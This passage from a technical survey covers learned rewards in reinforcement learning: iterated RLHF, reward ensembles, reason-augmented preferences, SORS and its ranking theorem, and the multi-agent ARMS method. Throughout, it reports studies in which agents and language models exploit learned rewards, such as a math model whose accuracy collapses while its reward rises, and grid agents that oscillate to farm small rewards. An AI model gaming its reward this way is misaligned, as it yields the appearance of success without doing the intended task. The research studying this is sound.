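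In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them and training a language model on that reward. A much larger reward model replaced the human judges. With the first round's frozen reward, the larger reward model's score for the language model's outputs fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred.

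Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also used more data. Training on only the latest round's comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also avoided the collapse, so the benefit did not come only from having more labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) obtained part of the benefit of fresh comparisons without collecting any, by giving more weight to old ones that resembled the current model's output.

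Updating the reward has limits too. Wolf and colleagues found that gains levelled off after three rounds and some exploitation of the reward remained after four. Models that had exploited a bad reward were also hard to repair, so restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Tien and colleagues had a more discouraging result. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten new runs with each other and with the old ones, then refitted the reward. The reward's accuracy stayed high, but the agents still performed poorly.

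A repaired reward can also stop working with longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that corrected rewards generally worked for new agents. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new agents trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

### Ensembles, varied data and stated reasons

Averaging an ensemble of reward networks helps when the networks make different errors in states missing from their training data, because a falsely high reward from one network then has less influence. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small two-room world where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. With a single network, many new agents did substantially worse than the agent trained alongside the reward, and some earned almost nothing. With five networks, every new agent did at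 least as well as the agent trained alongside the reward.

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the networks share. In the shooting game, five networks trained on the same three runs would all learn from the same evidence for points and for time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the average reward is unbiased, the expected shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of networks n grows. If the networks share a bias, a larger ensemble only leads more reliably to the policy that suits the biased reward.

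Experiments on language models fit this account. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several cases of reward exploitation that ensembles did not prevent. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the rewards of successive rounds helped little when the reward models were small, and more when they were larger. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged the answers of a model during training. This made the reward smoother, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The judges were not networks fitted to rankings, so this result is only indirect evidence about T-REX.

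Varied data address the shared mistake directly if they break the misleading correlation. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, so colour predicted the label as well as size did. A reward network that took camera images as input mostly learned to reward handling the red cube, so it classified 83% of new pairs correctly but only 17% after the colours were swapped.

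They then trained one network on several tasks, some with a larger red cube and others with a larger blue one. They also tested ReCouPLe, a method that uses a short reason for each preference, here "the cube is larger". It splits the network's representation of a run into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the matching part to explain the preference. The table shows accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap.

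| Training tasks | Comparisons only | Comparisons with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | 17% | not tested |
| Picking and pushing | 17% | 71% |
| Picking, pushing, placing and pulling | 53% | 96% |

Adding one task with the opposite colours did not help the ordinary network, and even with four tasks it did little better than guessing. In a version where the network received object positions instead of images, raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task helped only marginally when no reasons were given.

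The advantage of reasons is large, but the test favoured them because a program supplied the same correct reason for every comparison, naming the feature that mattered. When the researchers varied the reasons and tested the reward on a new task, accuracy was 66%, against 55% without reasons. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that people's explanations may be wrong or incomplete.

Another possible defence is to discourage the agent from leaving the states the reward was trained on. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the recorded behaviour from the agent's, and used it to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The agent learned to exploit the penalty network too, and its performance under the true reward got worse.

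## Using the environment's sparse reward to rank the agent's own trajectories

New comparisons can correct a learned reward that the agent has begun to exploit, but they usually take up a judge's time. If the environment provides its own reward, even a sparse one, each run's return can determine its rank without a judge. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in SORS, which learns a reward from the agent's own runs, ranked by extrinsic return, instead of from demonstrations ranked by a judge.

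SORS also has a different purpose from T-REX, which is meant to infer a goal that nobody has written down. In SORS, the extrinsic reward already defines the goal, and the learned reward only has to make it easier for the agent to learn to achieve it.

### The algorithm

SORS alternates between fitting a reward and training a policy:

1. Run a random policy and store its trajectories in a buffer with their extrinsic returns.
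2. Let the current policy act in the environment and add its trajectories to the buffer. When the buffer is full, drop old ones.
3. At regular intervals, draw pairs of trajectories from the buffer and label the one with the higher extrinsic return as better.
4. Update the reward network on these pairs with the T-REX loss.
5. Train the policy on the latest learned reward alone.
6. Return to step 2.

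The extrinsic reward affects the policy only through the labels in step 3. SORS uses only information that is also available to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and it works with any such algorithm.

The five-cell corridor illustrates the loop. Suppose a run stops after eight steps if it has not reached the goal, and the buffer holds runs A, B and C from the table below. For simplicity, each combination of cell and action has its own learned reward, initially zero, and the learned returns are undiscounted. One update on all three pairs of runs, with a step size of 1, gives a learned reward of +1 for a step right from cell 1, 2 or 3, −1 for a step left from cell 1, and −6 for a step left in cell 0. The other learned rewards stay at zero.

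| Run | Cells visited | Extrinsic return | Learned return after the first update | Learned return after A is compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.73 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0, 1, then 0 until time runs out | 0 | −37 | −37 |
| D (new) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 0.48 | 5 | −3.8 |

The learned reward now gives the agent information long before it reaches the goal. But no run has yet stepped left from cell 3, so the learned reward doesn't penalize that step. The agent can go back and forth between cells 2 and 3, collect +1 each time it steps right, and enter the goal at the last moment. Run D does this and gets a higher learned return than the direct walk.

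If the reward were frozen, the agent would keep behaving this way. In SORS, run D enters the buffer with an extrinsic return of 0.48, so it ranks below A. A single update on that pair lowers the learned reward for the steps that D repeated, and the learned returns again rank the runs in the same order as the extrinsic returns. But the agent can still collect learned reward by moving between cells 1 and 2 until a run that does so also enters the buffer.

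SORS keeps the T-REX loss but changes most of the rest of the method. The ranking grows during training as SORS adds the agent's latest trajectories. The reward network takes both the state and the action as input. The loss compares whole trajectories by their discounted returns under the learned reward, so SORS doesn't need to label segments by the ranks of their parent trajectories, as T-REX does.

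Memarian and colleagues began with 2,000 steps of random behaviour. A HalfCheetah run always lasts 1,000 steps, so on that robot the reward network started with two trajectories, which make only one pair to compare. Every 1,000 steps after that, they updated the network 100 times on batches of ten pairs. Over a million steps, this adds up to about a million sampled pairs, many of them repeats.

They also had to control the scale of the reward. The network reduces each state and action to four features between −1 and 1, then combines them using weights whose squares sum to 1, so the learned reward for each step lies between −2 and 2. The agent receives the average output of four such networks.

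Memarian and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why SORS might help even though it has no extra information. The first is that a neural network may find relevant features that a person would not think to write into a reward function. The second is that SORS benefits from assigning credit twice, once when it fits the reward to the ranked runs and again when the learning algorithm estimates future returns from that reward.

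### The theorem about rankings and optimal policies

Replacing the extrinsic reward could change what the agent learns to do. Memarian and colleagues address this with a theorem. They call two reward functions *total-order equivalent* if they rank every pair of trajectories the same way, including ties. In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, two such reward functions have the same optimal policies.

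The proof is short. Take any state s. In a deterministic environment, the highest expected return from s is the return of the single best trajectory that starts there. An action a is therefore optimal in s under the reward r if, for every other action b,

(highest return under r after a) ≥ (highest return under r after b).

Each side of the inequality is the return of one trajectory, so whether it holds depends only on how the two trajectories rank. If a second reward r' gives the same ranking, the best trajectory after each action is the same under both rewards, and so is the result of each comparison. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions in every state and the same optimal policies.

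As written, the definition is too strict to be very useful, because it covers every finite sequence of states and actions, even a single step. In the corridor, every step except the one into the goal has an extrinsic reward of zero. These steps all tie, so an equivalent reward must give them the same value c. Two of these steps in a row also have a return of zero and tie with a single step, which requires c + γc = c. So c is zero, and the only rewards equivalent to the sparse one are equally sparse.

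*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If two reward functions order all trajectory fragments identically, then every possible transition with zero reward under one also has zero reward under the other.

The proof compares only complete runs from the same state, so it needs a much weaker condition than the one in the definition. Dense rewards can meet this weaker condition. Skalse and colleagues show that potential-based shaping preserves the order of complete runs if all starting states have the same potential. For example, the shaped corridor reward in the first section kept the three runs in order but distinguished right from left at every step. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind SORS if we read it as a statement about complete runs.

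Even in this form, it requires the correct order over all possible runs, while training uses a sample. A robot could produce an unlimited number of trajectories, but an agent that takes a million steps in runs of 1,000 records only 1,000 of them, which form about 500,000 pairs. The loss encourages the correct order within that sample but doesn't guarantee it. Memarian and colleagues found that in practice the loss produced an order comparable to the true one. They left for future work losses that consider the whole ranking at once, which are related to the one in R4.

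Ranking most pairs correctly isn't enough, because the optimal policy depends entirely on which trajectories rank highest. With run D, one unexplored step put the wrong run at the top, even though the learned reward had ranked every recorded pair correctly. Continued training corrects such an error only if the agent tries the overrated behaviour and the reward network then learns to rate it correctly. Tien and colleagues refitted their rewards to new runs 50 times and still got poor agents, so this correction can't be taken for granted.

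### Why the environment has to be deterministic

When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking alone no longer determines the best policy. Suppose a safe action always leads to a return of 1, while a risky one leads to 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, with an expected return of 1.5. Replacing the 3 with 1.2 keeps the returns in the same order but lowers the risky action's expected return to 0.6, so the safe action becomes better.

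| Returns | Safe action | Risky action, bad luck | Risky action, good luck | Expected return of the risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Risky |
| Learned | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Safe |

Comparing the lucky outcome with the safe one shows only that 3 is more than 1, not by how much. Any value above 1 for the lucky outcome preserves this order, but the value must be above 2 to preserve the better choice.

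Minimising the loss does not produce the right spacing either. Chen and colleagues proved that it puts the middle of three ranked returns halfway between the other two, which makes the safe and risky actions tie.

A related problem arises when the learned reward cannot depend on an action's outcome, for instance because the run ends as soon as the agent has acted. Suppose the risky action returns 10 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, for an expected return of 4. The safe action always returns 1, so it ranks higher in 60% of comparisons between the two. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 60%, which makes the learned reward for the safe action higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The agent learns to prefer the action that ranks higher more often, even though its average return is a quarter as large.

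Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. They find that most kinds of data they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons are an exception because order alone is insufficient in stochastic environments. Comparing distributions of outcomes would provide the missing information. In the example, a judge who prefers the gamble to the safe return reveals that the lucky outcome is worth more than 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent labels would also show how far apart two returns are, but SORS always gives the same pair of runs the same label.

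SORS has the numerical returns but discards them once it has labelled the pairs. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a multi-agent method that also ranks its own episodes by outcome, after dropping ties, and loses the same information. The paper warns that a good ranking does not establish that the learned returns are calibrated.

### Replacing the reward or using it as a potential

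Memarian and colleagues could have preserved the optimal policies without assuming determinism by using the learned function as a potential and adding the resulting shaping term to the extrinsic reward. They decided against this because the effect of a potential can be "learned away".

Their argument relies on a proof by Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the future return. After each step, the algorithm moves the Q-value part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Wiewiora compares two agents that have the same experiences. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with each Q-value higher by the potential of the state.

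Suppose both agents step left in the corridor, from cell 1 (potential 0.81) to cell 0 (potential 0.729), with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first agent's Q-values start at zero. Its shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154, so its Q-value for the step falls by 0.077. The second agent's Q-value starts at 0.81 and moves halfway towards 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656, so it also falls by 0.077.

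This holds for every step, because the shaping reward in one agent's update equals the difference in the starting values in the other's. The two sets of Q-values therefore always differ by the potential of the state, which is the same for every action, so the same action has the highest Q-value in both. Agents that choose actions by comparing Q-values, including most that sometimes explore at random, behave identically.

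A potential is therefore equivalent to a set of initial guesses, which experience gradually overwrites. This temporary influence may be enough, since the purpose of shaping is to speed up learning. A replacement reward influences the agent for as long as it trains on that reward, which is an advantage only if the learned reward is right.

The equivalence is also less exact in the SORS experiments, where the robots move in continuous spaces and their value estimates come from neural networks. Wiewiora notes that potentials may still offer some benefit in continuous state spaces, or to agents with a restricted state representation. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) says that shaping and initialisation affect learning identically only under unrealistically strict conditions.

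Even a perfect potential can be of limited help if the agent starts with badly chosen Q-values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* examines a 25 × 25 grid in which the potential is the optimal value of each state. The shaped reward is then zero for optimal steps and negative for all others. An agent learns fastest if its initial Q-values are slightly below zero, because the Q-value of the first optimal action it tries in a state immediately rises above the rest. Memarian and colleagues did not test their learned function as a potential, so their experiments cannot show which option works better.

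In a 2026 survey of dynamic shaping, Bahrpeyma classifies SORS as a method that replaces the reward, not as reward shaping proper. Bahrpeyma grades formal guarantees from G1, for exact preservation of the original optimum, to G5, for none. SORS receives a G3 with an asterisk, which stands for "conditional optimal-policy agreement". The grade is based on the SORS theorem, which the asterisk marks as a result about the method's own criterion, not a guarantee that SORS preserves the original task's optimal policies.

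Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the potential is, even if it was learned badly. The SORS guarantee holds only if the learned reward reproduces the sparse reward's ranking of trajectories, so it is weakest when the learned reward is poor, which is when it would be most useful.

### Six robots with delayed rewards

Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated MuJoCo robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. They range from Swimmer, with 8 observed quantities and 2 motor commands, to Humanoid, with 376 and 17. The robots normally receive a reward at every step, mostly for moving forward. To make this reward sparser, Memarian and colleagues withheld it and gave the agent the accumulated total every 20 steps, or at the end of the run if that came sooner. *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) had used the same modification and found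 that PPO learned less well with the delayed reward than with the standard one.

Memarian and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the agent to collect reward while keeping its actions somewhat random. They compared three versions: SAC trained on the delayed reward, SAC trained on the original dense reward, and SORS, which trains SAC on the learned reward. Each version trained for one million steps with five random seeds.

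SORS learned faster than SAC with the delayed reward on all six robots. On every robot except HalfCheetah, it also learned about as fast as SAC with the hand-designed dense reward and reached a similar final level. On Swimmer, it learned a better policy than SAC did with the dense reward. Memarian and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that some rewards are easier to learn from than hand-designed ones.

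The learning curves are based on one test run per seed every 10,000 steps, so small differences between them are unreliable. The consistent advantage over the delayed reward is more convincing. Memarian and colleagues concede that the conditions of their theorem were "not strictly met", so the success on these robots is an empirical finding that the theorem alone does not explain.

Delaying the reward makes it much harder to tell which steps were good, but barely affects the ranking of whole runs. Without discounting, a run has the same return whether its rewards arrive at every step or every 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the value of a steady reward by about 9%, but it does so in every run, so the order hardly changes. SORS therefore received almost the same ranking of complete runs as it would have from the dense reward. SAC with the delayed reward had a harder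 task, because each reward depended on up to 20 earlier steps and could not be predicted from the current state and action.

The agent's runs could also be ranked before it had achieved anything. The reward formulas in *Quantification before Selection* (2022) show why. In the table, *speed* is forward speed, *effort* is the sum of the squared motor commands, and *force* is the sum of the squared external forces on the robot. The last column gives the average returns that *Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2018) reports for 100 runs of uniformly random actions.

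| Robot | Reward at each step | Average return of random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | speed − 0.001 × effort + 1 | 17.0 |
| Walker2d | speed − 0.001 × effort + 1 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | speed − 0.1 × effort | −272 |
| Ant | speed − 0.5 × effort − 0.0005 × force + 1 | −72.6 |

Any movement changes the speed term and any motor command incurs a penalty, so two random runs practically never have the same return. The +1 in Hopper is a constant reward for each step the robot remains "healthy", according to the Farama Foundation, which publishes the environment. A random run that stays upright longer therefore tends to rank higher, and the reward network can start learning from the first 2,000 steps. But in the corridor, all runs that miss the goal tie at zero. The experiments show that SORS handles delayed credit well, but not that it can cope with a reward the agent hasn't found yet.

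Memarian and colleagues also compared SORS with few other methods in these tests, on the grounds that SAC was already a strong baseline. They cite *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) as a source for the delayed tasks, and that paper had already reported large improvements over PPO with another dense reward learned from the agent's own runs. The SORS results do not show whether ranking is a better way to learn such a reward. Later comparisons with SORS address that question more directly.

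### ARMS: several agents that learn at once

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each is a *best response* to the others, meaning that no agent can increase its expected return by changing only its own policy.

In May 2026, Abboud and Gal extended SORS to multiple agents in *ARMS* (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems). Their method ranks each agent's trajectories by that agent's own extrinsic return. To extend the theorem, they hold all the other agents' policies fixed, so the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem in which the others are part of the environment. The state in this problem has to include what the other agents have observed so far, because their next actions may depend on it.

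If that problem is deterministic, the SORS theorem applies, so replacing the agent's reward with a total-order-equivalent one leaves its best responses unchanged. If this is true of every agent, whatever the others do, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

The proof assumes that the other agents' policies are deterministic too, which is a substantial restriction. Suppose the risky action from the earlier example returns 3 if a second agent goes left and 0 if it goes right. If the second agent goes left with probability q, the risky action has an expected return of 3q, which exceeds the safe return of 1 when q is above 1/3. If the learned return is 1.2 instead of 3, q must be above 5/6. Against an agent that goes left half the time, the best response changes from risky to safe, even though the order of the returns is the same.

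Equilibria in which agents choose at random are common in game theory, and some games have no others. The theorem does not guarantee that these equilibria are preserved. It also applies only loosely to the trained agents, because their policies assign probabilities to actions and change as they learn.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a path-finding task in a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles in 30% of the cells. Each agent had to reach a target without colliding with the others, and received a new target whenever it succeeded. Each agent saw the 11 × 11 area around it, including markers along a precomputed path to its target. The environment gave a reward of 0.01 for each marker reached but, as in the SORS experiments, held back the reward and delivered it every 20 steps.

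They compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with a hand-designed potential based on *Manhattan distance*, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the target, ignoring obstacles. They used two versions of PPO for several agents. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent estimates future returns from its own observations, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a shared estimate during training. The table shows the total original reward that IPPO agents accumulated by the end of training, averaged over ten seeds.

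| Agents | Steps between payouts | Delayed reward only | Hand-designed potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS collected the most reward in every row, and its advantage grew as rewards became less frequent. Lengthening the interval between rewards from 10 steps to 30 reduced its total by 20%, compared with 53% for the delayed reward alone. ARMS had no advantage when the environment gave its reward at every step. With MAPPO, the improvement was clearest for 16 and 32 agents, and at an interval of 10 steps MAPPO without ARMS was still fairly competitive.

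The gains are larger than one might expect from the quality of the labels. ARMS compares segments of only 16 steps, which is shorter than the usual interval between payouts, so some segments contain no payout. When a segment does contain one, the payout covers the previous 20 steps, and on average fewer than nine of those lie inside the segment. Much of the reward that decides the ranking was therefore earned before the segment began. The reward network still learned something useful, presumably because agents that are making steady progress were usually also making it a few steps earlier.

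Part of the advantage may also come from comparing against Manhattan distance, which ignores walls on a map where nearly a third of the cells are blocked. Because the environment already computes a path for each agent, a potential based on the remaining length of that path would have been a stronger test. Abboud and Gal also tuned the size of the reward network and report that shrinking the learned reward to a tenth of its original range greatly improved the results.

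Reward collected is an imperfect measure of success in these runs because the ARMS agents reached almost none of their targets and could earn reward by moving back and forth. Abboud and Gal therefore trained agents with a stronger incentive to explore, then tested them on 50 new maps. With 32 IPPO agents, ARMS led to 4.3 collisions per time step, compared with 6.6 for the hand-designed potential and 7.8 for the delayed reward alone. Agents trained with ARMS also generally collected reward faster on the new maps.

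## What the learned reward does before the first success

In the experiments with SORS and ARMS, the agents' first runs already had unequal returns, so they could be ranked. A *hard-exploration task* is one in which undirected behaviour almost never reaches any non-zero extrinsic reward. In such a task, the agent may fill its buffer with failed runs that all have a return of zero. The pairwise loss is designed for pairs in which one run is better than the other, and its effect on a tie depends on how the label is defined.

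### A buffer full of ties

In the loss that Memarian and colleagues published, the program draws two runs and counts the second as better if its extrinsic return is greater than or equal to the first's. If two runs are tied, the one drawn second therefore counts as better, so the preference reverses if the program later draws them in the opposite order.

Write d for the difference between the two learned returns. If both orders are equally likely, the average loss on a tied pair is

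½ log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(d)).

This is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.81 when d is 1 and 1.55 when d is 3. Training therefore pushes the learned returns of failed runs to be equal on average, and the network can't rank them better than chance. This result depends on drawing the two runs in random order. If the program always drew the older run first, the network would learn that newer runs are better.

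Runs can have equal returns even if the learned reward varies from step to step. In the five-cell corridor, for example, with a limit of eight steps and undiscounted returns, each combination of cell and action can have its own learned reward. One run steps right, steps back and then pushes left in cell 0 for the remaining six steps. Another walks to cell 3, walks back and pushes left in cell 0 for the last two. The two runs tie if the second run's four steps between cells 1 and 3 together earn as much as four pushes left in cell 0. A constant reward meets this condition, and so do many rewards that vary between steps.

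More failed runs would add more conditions of this kind, but none of these runs contains the step from cell 3 into the goal, so ties between them can't determine that step's reward. If the step has its own learned reward, that reward keeps its initial value. If a neural network computes the reward, the value shifts whenever training on other steps changes the shared parameters.

The SORS policy trains only on the learned reward, so it favours whichever behaviours the network happens to rate higher. Before the first success, these differences in rating come from the random initial parameters and the noise in the tie labels. Once the agent adopts an overrated behaviour, runs that show it enter the buffer and tie with the rest, so their higher learned reward tends to disappear. The agent can then move on to new behaviour, but only by accident, because the learned reward does not measure novelty.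 If the reward became completely flat, only SAC's preference for random actions would drive exploration.

### Updates without information

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) introduces ExploRS, which adds an exploration bonus to a learned reward. The paper offers the intuition that SORS and LIRPG "will not be able to make updates" to their learned rewards until the agent receives a non-zero extrinsic reward. This fits LIRPG well, because runs that all return zero don't show which change to the learned reward would raise the extrinsic return.

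The statement is not literally true of the published SORS loss, because ties do change the network's parameters. But these updates contain no information about where the goal is, and only train the network to score the failed runs equally. If the initial reward happened to favour progress towards the goal, ties among runs that progressed by different amounts would tend to remove that preference.

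Other ways of handling ties are possible, and they lead to different behaviour before the first success:

| Treatment of a tied pair | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|
| The run drawn second counts as better | Noisy changes that on average bring the returns together |
| Each run gets a label of one half | Steady changes that bring the returns together |
| The program drops the pair | None, so the initial reward stays as it was |

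The claim that no updates occur is exactly right for the last row. However, a disadvantage of dropping ties is that an arbitrary initial reward stays in place, and the policy can pursue it indefinitely.

A ranking needs unequal returns, and non-zero rewards don't guarantee them. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) uses FetchReach, a simulated robot-arm task in which each step has a reward of −1 until the arm reaches its target and 0 once it is there. Every reward before success is non-zero, but failed runs of equal length still have equal returns.

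Li and colleagues argue that methods like SORS have too few labelled examples when rewards are rare. Their alternative, SSRS (Semi-Supervised Reward Shaping), also learns from steps with zero reward. It assigns such a step one of the reward values the agent has already collected if a classifier is confident enough in the match. SSRS outperformed SORS on FetchReach, but the comparison used only three random seeds and plotted the best score so far, which can never fall.

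SSRS still needs a first success. If a task gives zero reward until the agent reaches the goal, SSRS's list of possible rewards contains only zeros until then. It therefore gives the agent no guidance before the first success, though it also avoids adding arbitrary rewards.

### How long the wait can be

Suppose a lock requires ten choices in a row, each between two options, and any error ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. With 20 choices, the average wait is about a million episodes.

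| Random play | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of episodes until the first success | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Average number of choices made by then | 2,046 | 2.1 million |
| Chance of a success within 2,000 choices | 62% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a success within 1 million choices | Almost 100% | 38% |

The last two rows match the SORS experiments, which began with 2,000 random steps and lasted a million steps. The random phase would probably open the shorter lock, so SORS would have something to rank from the start. With the longer lock, even a million random steps would more often than not produce no successes.

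Once SORS stops acting at random, an arbitrary learned reward can delay the first success. Suppose the reward leads the policy to make the right choice with probability 0.9 at five positions in the ten-choice lock and 0.1 at the other five. The agent is still right half the time on average, but it opens the lock only about once in 170,000 episodes. Ties should gradually weaken these preferences, but at best that returns the agent to random play.

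A run that fails at the tenth choice ties with one that fails at the first, so the ranking gives no credit for getting further.

### Replacing the extrinsic reward or adding to it

SORS replaces the extrinsic reward with the learned one, but an agent could instead train on the sum of the two. Devidze and colleagues used this variant in their experiments, so their results do not directly test the published method.

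Before the first success in a task like the lock, the two designs are equivalent. The extrinsic reward is zero at every step, so even when it is added, the learned reward alone trains the policy.

The first success changes the learned reward substantially. Suppose each option at each position in the lock has its own learned reward, initially zero. One update, with a step size of 1, compares the successful run with random failed runs and averages the changes:

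| Position in the lock | Reward for the right choice | Reward for the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | Just below 0 |

Half of the failed runs end at the first choice, a quarter at the second, and so on. The learned reward for a right choice increases whenever the successful run contains that choice and the failed run doesn't, so it increases most often for choices near the end. The extrinsic reward is given only for the final choice, but a single success is enough to make the learned reward higher for the right option at all ten positions.

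If the learned reward replaces the environment's reward, the policy learns nothing from the first success until the reward network has trained on it, which may take a while. If one of the 1,000 runs in the buffer is a success, only 0.2% of random pairs include it. SORS draws 1,000 pairs in each round of reward training, so about two are informative and the rest are ties.

These ties need not contradict the new information. For example, if every right choice earns a reward of 1 and an error at position k earns −(k − 1), every failed run has a learned return of 0 and the successful run has 10. Abboud and Gal's experiments with ARMS also suggest that some ties are tolerable. When the environment gave a reward every 30 steps, about 47% of randomly timed 16-step segments would have contained no reward, so about 22% of pairs would have tied at zero. Agents trained with ARMS still collected far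 more reward than agents trained on the delayed reward alone.

If the agent trains on the sum of the learned and extrinsic rewards, it gets the extrinsic reward as soon as it opens the lock, without waiting for the reward network. But the learned reward can still outweigh it. In SORS, learned rewards lie between −2 and 2 per step, so over ten steps they can add up to 20, compared with a single extrinsic reward of 1.

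Devidze and colleagues guarded against this in their experiment with neural networks. They limited the learned reward to between −0.1 and 0.1 per step and withheld it from the agent for the first 5,000 episodes, because its random initial values could have misled the agent.

Some successes may also never be used to train the reward network. In the same experiment, the buffer held the ten most recent runs, and the researchers updated the learned reward once every 20 runs. An isolated success therefore had only an even chance of still being in the buffer at the next update.

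### Small rewards in the wrong place

The first non-zero reward may come from a *distractor*, a state that gives a small reward and draws the agent away from the goal. Devidze and colleagues tested environments in which a distractor gave a reward of 0.01 and the goal gave 1. They point out that SORS uses only the order of returns, not their scale. A return of 0.01 therefore ranks above a return of 0, just as a return of 1 does.

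If the agent finds the distractor first, the run that reaches it ranks above every empty run, so the learned reward rises along the route to the distractor. The loss keeps falling as the gap between learned returns widens, so further training strengthens this preference. Discounting also ranks faster runs to the distractor above slower ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that collects the 0.01 after five steps returns about 0.0001 more than one that takes six. Because only the order of the runs matters, even this small difference teaches the agent to reach the distractor faster.

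Once the agent reaches the goal, the learned reward ranks the outcomes in the right order, but their scale is still wrong. In the table below, an empty run has a return of 0 and a run that reaches the goal has a return of 10. The last column shows the minimum probability of success that makes trying for the goal worthwhile, assuming a failed attempt gets no reward and the agent can always reach the distractor.

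| Returns | Distractor | Goal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic, rescaled | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Learned, equal numbers of each run | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Learned, 100 empty runs for each goal run | 7.3 | 10 | 73% |

In the middle row, the three kinds of run are equally common, so the pairwise loss is lowest when the distractor's return is halfway between the other two. In the last row, the distractor is compared with empty runs far more often than with goal runs, so minimizing the loss widens the gap between the distractor and empty runs and narrows the gap between the distractor and the goal. The learned reward therefore overrates the distractor most just after the first success, when the agent still rarely reaches the goal.

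The learned reward in ExploRS preserves scale because each update is multiplied by the difference between the actual return and an estimate of the expected return. If the estimate is zero, finding the distractor changes the learned reward a hundredth as much as finding the goal.

In a navigation task with distractors, agents that used this scale-preserving learned reward without an exploration bonus did worse than agents with no shaping. The version of SORS that added the extrinsic reward also did worse than no shaping. Losing the scale therefore cannot be the only reason that distractors trap an agent. Even a learned reward that preserves scale cannot direct the agent to a goal it has never reached.

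### Agents that move back and forth

In ARMS, Abboud and Gal's agents learned to oscillate between cells when trained with the original settings, so they collected many of the small 0.01 rewards for following their paths but reached almost none of their targets.

Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop between the policy and the reward network. Early in training, the agents often collide or block one another, so their trajectories cover only a narrow range of situations. The reward network trains on these similar trajectories and learns little about how to value anything else. The policy then adapts to this reward and produces more of the same behaviour. Abboud and Gal suggest that the problem was probably worse because all the agents shared one policy.

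To break the loop, they raised PPO's exploration coefficient, which encourages more varied actions, from 0.023 to 0.35. They measured success by *throughput*, the number of targets that all the agents together reached per time step. Multiplying their figures by the episode length of 256 steps gives the number of targets reached per episode:

| Algorithm | Agents | Targets at coefficient 0.023 | Targets at coefficient 0.35 |
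|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| IPPO | 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| IPPO | 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 |
| MAPPO | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| MAPPO | 16 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| MAPPO | 32 | 1.3 | 29.7 |

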